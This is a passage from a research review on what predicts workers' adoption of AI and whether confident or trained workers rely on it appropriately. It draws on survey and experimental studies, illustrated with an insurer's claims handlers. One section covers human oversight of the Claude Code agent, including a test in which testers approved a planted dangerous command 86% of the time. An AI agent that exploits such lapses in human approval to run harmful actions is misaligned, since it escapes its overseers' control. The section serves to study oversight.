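In 2023, however, people with the least and most complex jobs were readier to use AI than their lower confidence would suggest, enough to offset its effect almost exactly. Employers therefore could not infer from low confidence among staff with the most complex jobs that those staff were much less prepared to adopt AI.

### Surveys that include ease of use

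In *Understanding the usefulness–risk paradox in AI writing tool adoption*, Li, Liu and Zou (2026) measured self-efficacy and perceived ease of use among 518 Chinese undergraduates who already used AI tools for writing in English. In their model, self-efficacy affects perceived ease of use (coefficient 0.79) and perceived usefulness (0.24). Ease of use (0.65) and usefulness (0.25) affect attitude, which in turn affects "behavioural engagement" (0.80), a measure that combines intention with reported use.

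The model has no direct path from self-efficacy to attitude or engagement, so it assumes that confidence works through ease and usefulness and cannot test whether it does. The published correlations can't test this either, because they are calculated from the fitted model. For example, the correlation between self-efficacy and engagement (0.55) is, within rounding, the correlation between self-efficacy and attitude (0.68) multiplied by the path from attitude to engagement (0.80). Calculating a direct effect from these figures would give zero, whatever the students had answered.

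The data also cannot show that self-efficacy comes first. A model in which ease of use raises self-efficacy would fit equally well. This is plausible because a student who finds a tool easy may conclude that they are good at using it.

The correlation of 0.79 between the two beliefs is still useful, because the validation studies of the AI Self-Efficacy Scale did not report one. It is far higher than the correlations of about 0.3 in the original UTAUT data. The two scales passed the Fornell-Larcker test even though they shared 63% of their variance.

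A correlation that high makes it risky to leave ease of use out. In Akben and Dong's 2023 survey, self-efficacy had a correlation of 0.57 with use. Suppose they had also measured ease, and it had a correlation of 0.79 with self-efficacy. The direct effect of self-efficacy would then depend on how closely ease was related to use:

| Correlation between ease and use | Effect of self-efficacy on use | Effect of ease on use |
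|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.72 |

This calculation leaves out readiness and the other variables in the model, but it shows that confidence could correlate strongly with use without directly affecting it.

Ease of use may be a weaker predictor among workers than among students. In *Navigating workplace AI adoption*, Nguyen, Watson and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,047 US workers recruited through the research platform Prolific and another 177 recruited through ads on Meta's social media. The survey measured ease, usefulness, trust in AI, attitude, and intention to use AI at work. When the analysis also included usefulness and trust, ease predicted attitude in the larger sample (0.19) but not significantly in the smaller one (0.09). Trust was a much stronger predictor in both (0.56 and 0.62).

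The two results for ease are compatible, although Nguyen and colleagues call them inconsistent and caution against blaming sample size alone. The effect of ease on intention through attitude was 0.06 in the larger sample. In the smaller one, the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.04 to 0.29, which includes both zero and 0.06. Ease also strongly predicted usefulness in both samples, so it could have affected intention through usefulness.

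They did not measure self-efficacy, but they suggest that workers who rate AI as easy to use may partly be rating their own ability, since the scale they adapted includes the UTAUT item about becoming skilful. If they are right, holding ease of use constant would also remove some of the effect of confidence, so a direct effect of zero would not show that confidence has no effect of its own.

Wolfe, Price and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting UTAUT for the Age of AI* for putting self-efficacy back into UTAUT. In their view, AI users must "interpret probabilistic outputs, manage uncertainty, and calibrate oversight", and finding a system easy to use may not make people confident that they can supervise it. They surveyed 2,257 professionals at a multinational consulting firm and asked the 1,256 who used AI about ease of use, self-efficacy and how often they used it.

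These data could be used to test whether self-efficacy predicts frequency of use beyond ease of use. But Wolfe and colleagues set out to compare employees by experience, seniority and region, and did not estimate what predicts use. They also could not have tested whether confidence predicts who starts using AI, because they did not ask the 1,001 non-users about their beliefs, reasoning that these people had no experience on which to base their answers. That is fair for learning what users think of AI, but studying who adopts it requires measuring people's beliefs beforehand.

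Comparisons between groups offer some evidence that the two beliefs differ. Of the two, only perceived ease of use varied with seniority, and only self-efficacy varied by region. These differences were small, accounting for about 1% to 2% of the variation between people.

Seniority also predicted adoption, with 70% of directors using AI compared with 50% of consultants. Self-efficacy was similar at every level among AI users, so the gap may have more to do with opportunity than with confidence. Wolfe and colleagues suggest that senior staff have more discretion and better access to resources.

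Wolfe and colleagues' self-efficacy items don't fit their argument well, because the items follow the older UTAUT ones and don't mention judging output. So even if they had found a direct effect on use, it would not have shown that confidence in supervising AI caused it.

Shao, Nah and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding User Attitudes Towards AI-Enabled Technologies*, also combined self-efficacy with TAM, in a national survey of 1,252 people in the United States. They found that people's views of AI ethics mediated between self-efficacy and the technological factors in their model, leading to more favourable attitudes. Confidence may therefore be linked to adoption through beliefs that neither TAM nor UTAUT includes. But Shao and colleagues were explaining attitudes, and people can approve of AI without using it much.

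### AI agents

Confidence might matter more for AI agents, which can plan a task and use other software to carry it out. A claims handler who delegates a whole claim to an agent has more steps to supervise than one who reads a fraud score.

Yang, Feng and Yang (2026), in *How AI threat perception relates to post-adoptive AI agent engagement*, surveyed 387 knowledge workers in China who had used agents every week for at least six months. Self-efficacy predicted how deeply they engaged with agents (coefficient 0.41). So did "defensive motivation", the wish to avoid unemployment or being left behind, with an almost identical coefficient. The researchers included both in the same model, so confidence predicted engagement even among people with similar defensive motives.

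Yang and colleagues did not include ease of use. Before the survey, they interviewed 13 people who used or developed agents and sorted their comments into themes. The self-efficacy theme included the comment that "operation is indeed very easy" and another saying that ordinary people can master agents. Davis would have counted the first as perceived ease of use. Yang and colleagues adapted their questionnaire using typical expressions from the interviews, so the coefficient of 0.41 may combine the effects of self-efficacy and perceived ease of use.

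The five self-efficacy items cover learning complex AI tools, understanding how they operate, applying them to work, solving problems through self-study, and helping to customise agents. None is about noticing that an agent has done something wrong. The items also overlap somewhat with the outcome, because the researchers designed the engagement scale to cover taking part in customisation.

Yang and colleagues surveyed only established users, so they missed anyone who had avoided agents or given up on them. This may explain one of their more surprising findings, that workers who felt more threatened by AI were more engaged with agents, through higher self-efficacy and stronger defensive motivation. Yalcinkaya and Bidwell, however, describe job insecurity as a barrier to AI acceptance and use, and rank it as the second most important individual influence, after trust. Both could be right if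 fear leads some people to master agents and others to avoid or abandon them before six months of use.

People with little confidence may be missing from the sample because they gave up on AI early. A survey of those who remain could then understate how much confidence matters for adoption.

Yalcinkaya and Bidwell list trust, job insecurity, personality, age, experience and skill among the main individual influences on adoption, but not self-efficacy. This is weak evidence against confidence as a predictor of adoption, since a review reflects what researchers chose to study. But their list suggests other variables to include in a test. For instance, an employee who trusts AI may both use it more and feel more confident using it.

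### Use can build confidence

Suppose an insurer installs the fraud software in one of two branches. At the start, all the handlers rate their confidence with it at 3 out of 5. Three months later, those using the software rate their confidence at 4, while the rest still rate theirs at 3. A survey at that point would find that all the more confident handlers use the software and none of the others do, even though confidence had no influence on who started using it.

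Using AI may also build confidence, because mastering a task is one of the main ways people become confident about it. One person Yang and colleagues interviewed had thought agents were too difficult until a tool produced draft designs from their prompts. Another said, "Fear pushed me in, but solving problems kept me." Akben and Dong acknowledge that use may build self-efficacy, and that people who are ready to adopt AI may seek out the experiences that make them confident. Their two surveys don't show which came first, since use and confidence would both have risen between 2023 and 2025 either way.

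Experimental evidence shows that using AI leads people to use it more. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of simple tasks, such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medallist, with 2,691 people in total. In the third study, they randomly assigned people to do two tasks either with a chatbot or alone, then gave them two easy tasks and let them choose whether to use the chatbot. Those who had started with the chatbot used it on 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone.

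The study assigned the first tasks at random, so the gap cannot have arisen because confident people chose AI from the start. But it did not measure whether the chatbot made people more confident, so habit could equally have caused the gap. It also covered only a single session, which is weak evidence of what employees do over months.

An insurer could test whether confidence leads to use, or use to confidence, by asking handlers about ease and confidence before installing the software. It would then record how much they use it and repeat the questions later. If initial confidence predicts later use among handlers who expected the software to be equally easy, then confidence predicts adoption beyond expected ease. Use is building confidence if early use predicts later confidence. Both could be true, and the insurer would need to know how strong each effect was before paying for a course to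 raise confidence.

The later answers are not necessarily better informed, though. In Yu and colleagues' third study, people who had just used the chatbot were more likely than others to believe it was the faster way to do the easy tasks. In the second study, it was slower on easy tasks.

### Mistaken beliefs about saving effort

In that second study, Yu and colleagues asked one group to predict how much time and effort a set of tasks would take with and without AI, and another group to do the tasks. On average, the first group expected AI to save 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved 7.5 seconds, a saving too small to distinguish from zero. On the easy tasks, people took about 70 seconds with AI and 60 without it, largely because writing a prompt took so long.

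People predicted the effort of using AI almost perfectly (1.76 on a seven-point scale, against an actual 1.74), but they overestimated the effort of working alone (2.66, against an actual 2.36). They therefore expected AI to save more effort than it did. A questionnaire about ease of use would miss this error because it covers only the effort of using AI. Two claims handlers could likewise find the fraud software equally easy to use, and feel equally confident with it, yet use it to different extents because one of them thinks reading the documents would be exhausting.

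The first study raises doubts about surveys that measure only intention. One group said whether they would prefer to do each task alone or with AI, and chose AI for 33% of tasks. Another group did the tasks and used AI for 47%. On easy tasks the figures were 20% and 38%. Intention could still predict who will use AI the most if everyone underestimates their future use by a similar amount, but the study cannot test this because the two groups consisted of different people.

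### Fear of looking dependent on AI

Some people use AI less than they would like to because of what others might think. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 US freelancers on Upwork to categorise images. The workers gave an answer, saw an AI recommendation and could then change their answer. An HR specialist would later review their results and help decide who got a second, better-paid job.

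Almog randomly varied what the workers expected the specialist to see. Workers switched to the AI's recommendation in 30.5% of cases when the specialist would see only their accuracy. The rate fell to 26.2% when the specialist would also see how often they switched, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. Workers spent slightly longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate, and the workers became no better at choosing when to switch.

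The workers had no obvious reason to hide their use of AI. Almog had told them that the specialist would judge how accurate they were likely to be at the same task, again with AI. In another version of the experiment, they also knew that the specialist had heard about their strong track records, but this made no difference.

The workers' main worry seems to have been that relying on AI would make them look unsure of themselves. After the task, they could choose whether public feedback on their profile would emphasise their effort, skill or confidence in their own judgment. The share who chose confidence more than doubled when the feedback would also reveal whether they had used AI more than average.

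This makes it harder to predict adoption from confidence. Almog changed who could see the workers' choices but kept the task and the AI the same, so differences in ease of use cannot explain the result. Workers who want to appear confident may also avoid AI, which would weaken the link between reported confidence and AI use. People who are embarrassed about relying on AI may under-report it in surveys such as Akben and Dong's. Almog cites research that found such under-reporting in a university survey.

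The workers' fears were reasonable. When Almog rehired some of them to rate other workers, they marked people down for relying on AI, even though their own pay depended on picking someone accurate. On average, following three more AI recommendations lowered a worker's rating slightly more than getting one answer wrong. An insurer that lets managers see how often each claims handler follows the fraud score could therefore discourage handlers from using it, even if they are confident and find the software easy to use.

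## Whether confident workers rely on AI more appropriately

A claims handler who uses the fraud software every day may still follow it on the wrong claims. Confidence might help to prevent this, but that depends on what the handler is confident about. Suppose a language model summarises a claim that includes a long medical report. The handler can have:

- *confidence in the AI*, the belief that the model can write an accurate summary;
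- *confidence in their own ability at the task*, the belief that they could write an accurate summary without AI;
- *confidence in evaluating the output*, the belief that they could tell whether the model's summary is accurate.

Confidence in evaluating the output is closest to oversight self-efficacy. It can differ from confidence in one's own ability to do the task. A handler with little medical knowledge may doubt that they could summarise the report unaided, yet feel sure that they could check a finished summary against it line by line. Another might write excellent summaries but doubt that they would notice omissions in someone else's.

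These beliefs could also have opposite effects. The more a handler trusts the model, the less reason they have to check its work. A handler who is confident in evaluating output could see checking as worthwhile, or could decide that a quick glance is enough.

### What workers report

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Participants described 936 tasks they had used it for. For each task, they rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were in doing it without AI, in the AI's ability to do it, and in evaluating the AI's output. They also answered yes or no to whether they had thought critically, and said yes for 59% of the tasks.

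| Confidence in | Coefficient | p-value | Chance of a yes after a one-point rise, starting from 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI | −0.69 | below 0.001 | 43% |
| One's own ability at the task | 0.26 | 0.026 | 66% |
| Evaluating the output | 0.31 | 0.046 | 67% |

The coefficients are changes in log-odds, which the last column converts into probabilities. All three come from one model, so each holds the other two constant, along with the type of task and how much people generally reflect on their work. After Lee and colleagues corrected the p-values for the number of tests they ran, the result for evaluating output only just meets the usual 0.05 standard.

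Confidence in the AI for the specific task had by far the strongest link. Once the model included it, people's general trust in generative AI made no difference (−0.01), which supports Bandura's advice to ask about particular tasks.

The main weakness is that people reported their own critical thinking. Someone who believes they are good at evaluating AI output may also be more willing to call what they do critical thinking. The term also covered several activities. In their written answers, 114 participants described checking output against outside sources, but 45 described adjusting its style and 30 described working on their prompts. A worker who rewrote a summary in a friendlier tone could therefore truthfully report critical thinking without having checked any facts.

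More critical thinking isn't always better. Some participants said they skipped it because the task was trivial, which may have been the right decision. The survey did not record which outputs contained errors.

Lee and colleagues also asked how much AI had changed the effort of six mental activities, such as recalling facts and evaluating work, on a scale from −2 (much less effort) to 2 (much more). Confidence in the AI predicted less effort in five of them, including evaluation (coefficient −0.23). Confidence in one's own ability predicted slightly more effort in evaluation (0.10). Confidence in evaluating the output did not predict a change in any of the six, including evaluation (−0.01).

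That last result is indirect evidence against the view that confidence in supervising AI affects adoption by making checking seem easier. If that view were right, people who were sure they could evaluate the output should have reported less effort in evaluating it. The evidence is indirect because participants compared the effort with and without AI, and a confident person might find evaluation easy in both cases.

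### A survey that combined the three

Akgun and Toker (2026), in *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?*, asked 891 college students the same three confidence questions, 645 of them in the United States and 246 in Türkiye. The questions were about confidence in general, not about a particular task. They also made the critical thinking question more specific by mentioning the quality and reliability of the output, and excluded 26 people who could not support their answer by naming something they had done.

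Akgun and Toker combined the three answers into a single score, which had no significant direct link to critical thinking (0.056, p = 0.336) but a very small indirect one (0.029, p = 0.008). More confident students had more practical experience with AI. Students with more experience were more likely to divide work deliberately between themselves and the tool and to rework its output, and both habits predicted critical thinking. The links from confidence to experience, and from the two habits to critical thinking, did not differ significantly between the two countries.

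This adds a plausible explanation of how confidence might improve supervision, through practice and the habits that come with it. But the students answered all the questions at one time, so the habits could also have built the confidence.

The missing direct link does not contradict Lee and colleagues' findings. In their model, if a worker became one point more confident in all three respects, the log-odds would change by −0.69 + 0.26 + 0.31 = −0.12. This is close to zero, so a combined score would have hidden the separate links in their survey too.

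It is also doubtful that the students saw the three as one belief. Akgun and Toker combined the answers because a factor analysis, which groups questions by how similarly people answer them, produced a single factor, but the method cannot properly identify more than one factor from only three questions. The question about evaluating output fitted worst, sharing only about 22% of its variance with the factor, and the combined score's reliability was 0.615, below the conventional minimum of 0.70. Akgun and Toker suggest that the answers converged because the questions were so general. If that is right, an insurer that asks handlers how confident they are "with AI" will get answers that mix trust in the software with trust in themselves.

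### Failing to notice what is missing

Experiments can show what people do with flawed AI output. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked 200 US adults to plan four events, including a camping trip and a staff retreat. Participants could request AI advice that the researchers had generated beforehand, with one important step deleted from each plan. The camping advice, for example, left out how to get to the campsite. The most complete plan for each event won $10.

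Confidence strongly predicted who asked the AI for advice. A rise of one standard deviation in confidence in the AI multiplied the odds of asking by about five, while the same rise in confidence in one's own planning cut them by about four-fifths. Confidence was a much weaker predictor of what people did with the advice. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between plan and advice rose by 0.02 with the same increase in confidence in the AI and fell by 0.03 with the same increase in confidence in one's own planning. Most people copied heavily, and 53% of the plans written with advice were more than 80% similar to it.

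The deleted step appeared in 15% of plans by people who had requested advice and 30% of plans by those who had not. Neither confidence in the AI nor self-confidence predicted who included the step.

People who ask for advice may be worse planners, so in a second experiment the researchers randomly assigned 300 people to receive advice or not, and deleted more steps from the advice. People with advice included 18% of the deleted steps, compared with 25% for those without, so seeing the advice made people miss steps they would otherwise have thought of. Their plans were still better overall, covering 56% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 44% without advice. Receiving advice also raised people's confidence in the AI by about a quarter of a standard deviation, even though the advice was incomplete.

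Colombatto and colleagues describe their findings as inconsistent with the link Lee and colleagues found between self-confidence and critical thinking. They suggest that people may not have thought an imaginary dinner party was worth much checking, or may have had too little practice with generative AI. Lee and colleagues surveyed weekly users, whereas about a third of the participants in Colombatto and colleagues' first experiment had never used it.

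The two studies also measured different outcomes, which is at least as likely an explanation. Lee and colleagues recorded whether people said they had thought critically, while Colombatto and colleagues recorded whether a missing step was added to the plan. A worker can think hard about the steps on the screen without considering what is missing.

The two papers also conflict less than the discussion suggests. In the second experiment, people with more confidence in their own planning included more of the deleted steps, by about five percentage points for each standard deviation (p = 0.002). But the link was about as strong among people who received no advice and so had no output to check, so confident planners were probably just better at planning. Similarly, a handler who knows that a serious road accident usually has witnesses may notice that none appear in a summary, however confident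 they are in their ability to check summaries.

Neither experiment measured confidence in evaluating the output. The closest question, in the first experiment, was how confident people were in "working with" AI on the event, which resembles an item from an AI self-efficacy questionnaire. Answers correlated so strongly with confidence in the AI's information (0.77) that the researchers merged the two measures. A high score on a broad AI self-efficacy questionnaire may therefore partly reflect trust in the tool, which was associated with less critical thinking in Lee and colleagues' survey.

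The first experiment also came unusually close to comparing confidence with perceived ease of use. Participants rated how comfortable they were working with AI, and how much difficulty and effort it took to get a helpful response. None of these ratings predicted how often people had asked for advice once the analysis included their views of their own planning and the AI's helpfulness. None clearly predicted how closely they followed the advice either. But participants gave these ratings after the task. The researchers had also written the prompts for them, so they had little reason to find the tool difficult.

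### Keeping a case or handing it to the AI

In *Believing vs. Achieving*, Spitzer and Holstein (2026) studied an earlier decision, whether to let the AI handle a case at all. They gave 240 US residents 12 cases each. Each case listed a person's age, education, occupation and working hours, and the question was whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants rated how well suited they and the AI were to the case, then chose who would answer it. The AI was right 77% of the time. Participants later answered every case themselves, so the researchers could tell whether each choice had led to a correct answer.

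Participants had also rated themselves and the AI in general before they started. Spitzer and Holstein looked at what happened when someone's rating for a particular case was higher than their general rating:

| Rating above the general one | Effect on handing the case to the AI | Effect on getting it right |
|---|---|---|
| For oneself | −3.07 | −0.36 |
| For the AI | 1.12 | 0.16 (p = 0.073) |

These coefficients are also changes in log-odds. When people felt more capable than usual, they were much less likely to hand the case over to the AI and somewhat less likely to end up with the right answer, so their confidence was a poor guide to whether they should keep a case. When they rated the AI more highly than usual, they handed over more cases, with no clear gain in accuracy. This fits the view that accurate confidence matters more than high confidence, although the researchers did not manipulate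 the ratings.

The researchers also gave some participants charts showing how income varied with each feature, how the AI's accuracy varied, or both. Either set of charts alone made people act more strongly on their confidence in themselves, and all three versions made them act more strongly on their confidence in the AI. None significantly changed how confidence was related to getting the answer right. Such information may therefore make people more decisive without improving their decisions.

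Spitzer and Holstein use the term "AI optimism" for people's tendency to rate the AI as more suitable on particular cases than in general. People who saw no charts rated its suitability at 65% in general and 75% on particular cases. The term is questionable because the AI was right on 77% of cases, so the higher rating may have been nearer the truth, although the ratings were not exactly estimates of accuracy. People who saw only the charts about the AI's accuracy rated its suitability at 72% in general and 75% on particular cases, so they showed less "optimism" mainly because their general rating was higher.

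Participants never saw the AI's answers, which limits what the experiment shows about supervision. Claims handlers would face a similar choice if their insurer let them send some claims for automatic processing. But a handler who reads an AI summary can compare it with the documents before accepting it, and oversight self-efficacy is about that comparison. Spitzer and Holstein think their findings carry over to AI that gives advice, but their experiment didn't test this.

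### Experienced users of AI agents

Usage data from Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, show how people supervise real work over many months. Users can approve each action or let the agent act without asking. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a February 2026 report on Anthropic's research, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. Blockchain News reports that this rose to over 40% for people who had reached 750 sessions, and that new users interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for experienced users.

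These numbers could reflect calibrated oversight, in which experienced users may have learned which work needs no approval and stepped in when something looked wrong. They could also reflect users who were tired of clicking, since Claude Code at the time asked for approval of every action by default. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces Anthropic's text, notes that part of the shift may come from users changing this setting to suit their preferences.

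Interruptions could also rise because users change a setting, without anyone becoming more watchful. A user who approves actions one at a time can refuse a bad one when the agent asks, but a user who has switched approvals off has to interrupt the agent to stop it. The experienced group also excludes everyone who gave up on the agent early.

Like an acceptance rate, rates of interruption and automatic approval don't show whether reliance is appropriate unless someone knows where the errors were. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 turns and makes errors on 60. A user who interrupts 9% of turns might catch all 60 errors and interrupt needlessly 30 times, or interrupt needlessly 90 times and catch none. A user who interrupts 5% of turns could catch as many as 50 errors or none. A rise from 5% to 9% could therefore mean much better or much worse supervision. Automatic approval is just as ambiguous,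 because it can be sensible or reckless depending on how much harm the actions could do.

A later test did include a known error. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. That approval rate might be reasonable if almost all the requests are safe, so Anthropic tested whether users would refuse a dangerous one. It had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

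In this test, then, a high approval rate did hide poor supervision, and a long run of requests seems to have made it worse. Anthropic was arguing for its own automatic checks, which have replaced manual approval as the default on several plans since August 2026. The testers also worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk. The article does not report how confident they were. It also does not report how often they refused safe commands, so it covers over-reliance but not under-reliance.

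Knowledge of the subject seems to help people direct agents. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, using an AI model to rate each user's expertise at the task from the transcript. Novices' sessions succeeded, with firm evidence such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Among sessions that ran into trouble, the figures were 4% for novices and 15% for experts. The comparisons adjust for the kind of work, its estimated value and the user's broad occupation.

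However, the ratings measure users' expertise, which is different from their confidence. The model based the ratings partly on what users asked the agent to verify and on whether they corrected the agent or it corrected them, so the ratings already include some skill at supervision. Anthropic also could not observe what happened to the work afterwards, so a session could count as a success even if the user and the agent both missed an error that the tests did not cover.

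### Reported thinking and correct decisions

None of this research shows that workers' confidence in evaluating AI output predicts whether they accept it when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Of the studies here, only Lee and colleagues' analysed that confidence separately. It found that the confidence predicted whether workers said they had thought critically, but not how much effort they said they had spent. Colombatto and colleagues, and Spitzer and Holstein, recorded whether answers were right, but they measured people's confidence in themselves and in the AI, not in evaluating its output. The earlier experiments on calibrating self-confidence also concerned people's own answers.

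This leaves the question open. Confidence in evaluating output may well improve reliance, since a handler who expects a check to be fruitless has little reason to make one. But more checking can also lead to more mistaken rejections. Suppose two groups of handlers each review 100 AI verdicts, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong:

| | Less confident group | More confident group |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts accepted, out of 80 | 76 | 68 |
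| Wrong verdicts rejected, out of 20 | 8 | 14 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 84 | 82 |

The confident group catches more of the AI's errors but makes slightly fewer correct decisions overall. The insurer might still prefer this group if accepting a wrong verdict costs far more than rejecting a right one. The confident group would probably also report more critical thinking, but a survey of such reports could not distinguish this outcome from one in which confidence made workers better at both rejecting wrong verdicts and accepting right ones.

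Researchers could tell the two apart by comparing claims handlers' confidence with their results on a mix of correct output and planted errors, but they would also have to test how well the handlers do the same work without AI. Otherwise, confidence in evaluating output might appear to improve reliance only because handlers who know more about claims are both more confident and better at spotting errors.

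## Whether teaching workers about uncertainty improves reliance

If supervising AI depends on understanding how it goes wrong, teaching people about its errors should improve their reliance on it, and should help more than software training or a simpler screen. *Critical Thinking with Generative AI* (2026) borrows a distinction from education research between procedural knowledge, which consists of sequences of actions, and conceptual knowledge, which is an understanding of principles and how they relate. A claims handler who knows to investigate only claims that score above 50% has procedural knowledge. Conceptual knowledge would include understanding why claims that score 30% might be fraudulent only 12% of the time, and what could change that.

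Training can change what people know about AI, how confident they are, and whether they accept its good advice and reject its bad advice. In the trials so far, these outcomes have often not changed together.

### Lessons and warnings about AI error

In 2021, Chiang and Yin found that people accepted less of an AI system's bad advice after reading a short warning that the system does worse on unfamiliar data. In 2023, Morrill and Noetel found that a five-minute text on AI reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. Puppart and Aru (2025) describe both results in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, but did not find the same benefit in their own study.

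Researchers randomly assigned 36 Estonian high school students to read one of two texts. The shorter one introduced ChatGPT and its strengths. The longer one also explained how ChatGPT predicts text, what its limitations are, and how to write prompts and use it wisely, with screenshots of its mistakes. Students then saw ChatGPT's answers to eight maths puzzles and decided whether to use each one. Half of the answers were wrong.

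| | Introduction only | Introduction plus lesson on how ChatGPT works and errs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 80.9% | 63.2% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 44.1% | 51.3% |
| Right decisions about whether to use ChatGPT's answer | 62.5% | 57.2% |

The lesson made students reject significantly more correct answers. It may also have made them reject more wrong ones, but the study was too small to tell. The published averages are compatible with anything from a 27-point drop in over-reliance to a 13-point rise. If these averages are accurate, the lesson increased rejection of correct answers by 17.7 points and of wrong answers by 7.2, so it would help overall only if ChatGPT were wrong about 71% of the time or more.

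Students who read the lesson felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not significantly so about its limitations. Their confidence in their answers was almost the same as the other group's (3.6 and 3.7 out of 5). Across both groups, students rejected a wrong answer 69 times but then found the right one only 22 times, which is not much better than guessing.

A much shorter message worked better on an easier task. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked 175 students to play doctors and sort pictures of fictional tissue samples by whether they had more dark or light cells. A simulated AI labelled the first 60 samples and got all ten of one type wrong. The students then sorted 25 more samples without it.

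| What students read beforehand | Errors on that type, with AI | Errors on that type, later without AI | Students' estimate of the AI's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the AI's recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% | 27% |
| 80% of the AI's recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% | 35% |
| Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% | 22% |

The AI's error rate was 17%. Students who had read nothing about accuracy gave the closest estimates afterwards, yet they had followed the AI's bad advice most often, so knowing roughly how often the AI was wrong didn't stop them from following it. The first and last groups differed significantly only towards the end of the AI-assisted stage. Neither message made students noticeably worse at the samples the AI had labelled correctly.

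In a second experiment, with 198 people, a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes cut errors on the affected samples from about 30% to 17%. In a third experiment, people who read the warning and had AI support still made more errors than people who worked without AI.

These warnings hardly explained how AI makes mistakes, so they were more like reminders than conceptual training. They probably worked because anyone could check a label by looking at the picture, whereas Puppart and Aru's students had to solve a hard puzzle. A similar reminder might prompt a claims handler to check the dates in an AI summary against the original documents. It would help less with a misleading fraud score, because nothing on the screen shows the true rate.

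### Longer courses

Professionals can still follow bad AI advice after long training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. They then diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers put errors in three of the six recommendations.

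Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed set scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. If the whole difference came from the three flawed cases, physicians scored about 28 points lower on average in those cases. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the flawed advice lowered the group's score this much even though some physicians never looked at it.

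The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not fully protect physicians from bad advice. It can't show whether the training helped, because untrained physicians might have lost 14 points or 30. A related trial by researchers at LUMS, a university in Lahore, has the same limitation. LUMS reports that 58 physicians scored 71% with GPT-4o and 43% with conventional online resources. All of them had taken a 20-hour course that covered recognising AI errors, so the trial measured the benefit of having AI, not the benefit of the course.

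*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) compared 76 middle-school students who attended a workshop with 40 who did not, as they worked on science tasks with a language model. AI for Education's *How AI Literacy Changes Student Use of AI* says the two-hour workshop covered how language models work, why they fail, and habits such as adding context to prompts and asking follow-up questions. Trained students judged more accurately whether the AI's responses were correct, and they asked follow-up questions more often (59% compared with 28%).

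This is better evidence that training can improve judgment of AI output. However, the school timetable determined which classes attended, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The workshop also taught students to ask follow-up questions, so asking them shows that students followed instructions, not necessarily that they understood why AI errs. Students' confidence about AI did not predict how well they used it.

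Even the effect of training on knowledge depends on how researchers measure it. In *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025), trainees from the US Navy and local colleges took a course for AI users. They improved on the quizzes after each unit but not significantly on two broader tests of AI literacy. The groups were small, with about a dozen trainees in the first, so the study could have missed a modest improvement. Still, an insurer that tests its claims handlers only on the slides they have just seen may overestimate what they have learned.

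Trust can also change independently of what people learn. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) had 141 people play the part of a language model in training and compared them with 133 people in a control group. The role-players rated their own AI literacy higher (55.2 compared with 51.4), but trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups, possibly because both sets of materials discussed AI's limitations. Any course that mentions the fraud software's mistakes could make a claims handler more suspicious of it without making them better at telling which scores are wrong.

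### Teaching people where AI fails

A course could teach an AI system's specific weaknesses instead of general facts about AI. In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues taught people when an AI system tends to err. The lessons improved people's accuracy when an image-recognition model helped them classify pictures, but not when a language model helped them answer exam questions. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) examined why the lessons failed with the language model in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*.

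Stringham and colleagues repeated the exam-question study but measured how well people predicted when the language model would fail, rather than whether people answered correctly. After the lesson, 18 of the 20 participants predicted failures better, and the average improvement was large (0.88 standard deviations).

The two outcomes can differ because someone may know that the AI is unreliable on a question and still be unable to answer it, as was true of many students in Puppart and Aru's study. The study that used the same 20 questions before and after the lesson had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the questions twice. Most of its participants were also doctoral students in language technology or their friends, who may learn this material more easily than most employees.

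The lessons amounted to rules, such as avoiding the model for a certain kind of equation, and participants sometimes applied them to the wrong questions. Their accuracy at predicting failures rose from 13% to 87% on questions about general facts but fell from 64% to 12% on questions about moral scenarios. Stringham and colleagues attribute such declines to people matching questions to descriptions that did not clearly apply. This supports the argument that rules are not enough when cases vary, although the study did not test whether people with a deeper understanding would have done better.

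A weakness is worth teaching only if it is common and easy to separate from cases the AI handles well. Stringham and colleagues measure these two properties as follows:

coverage = AI errors that fit the pattern ÷ all AI errors

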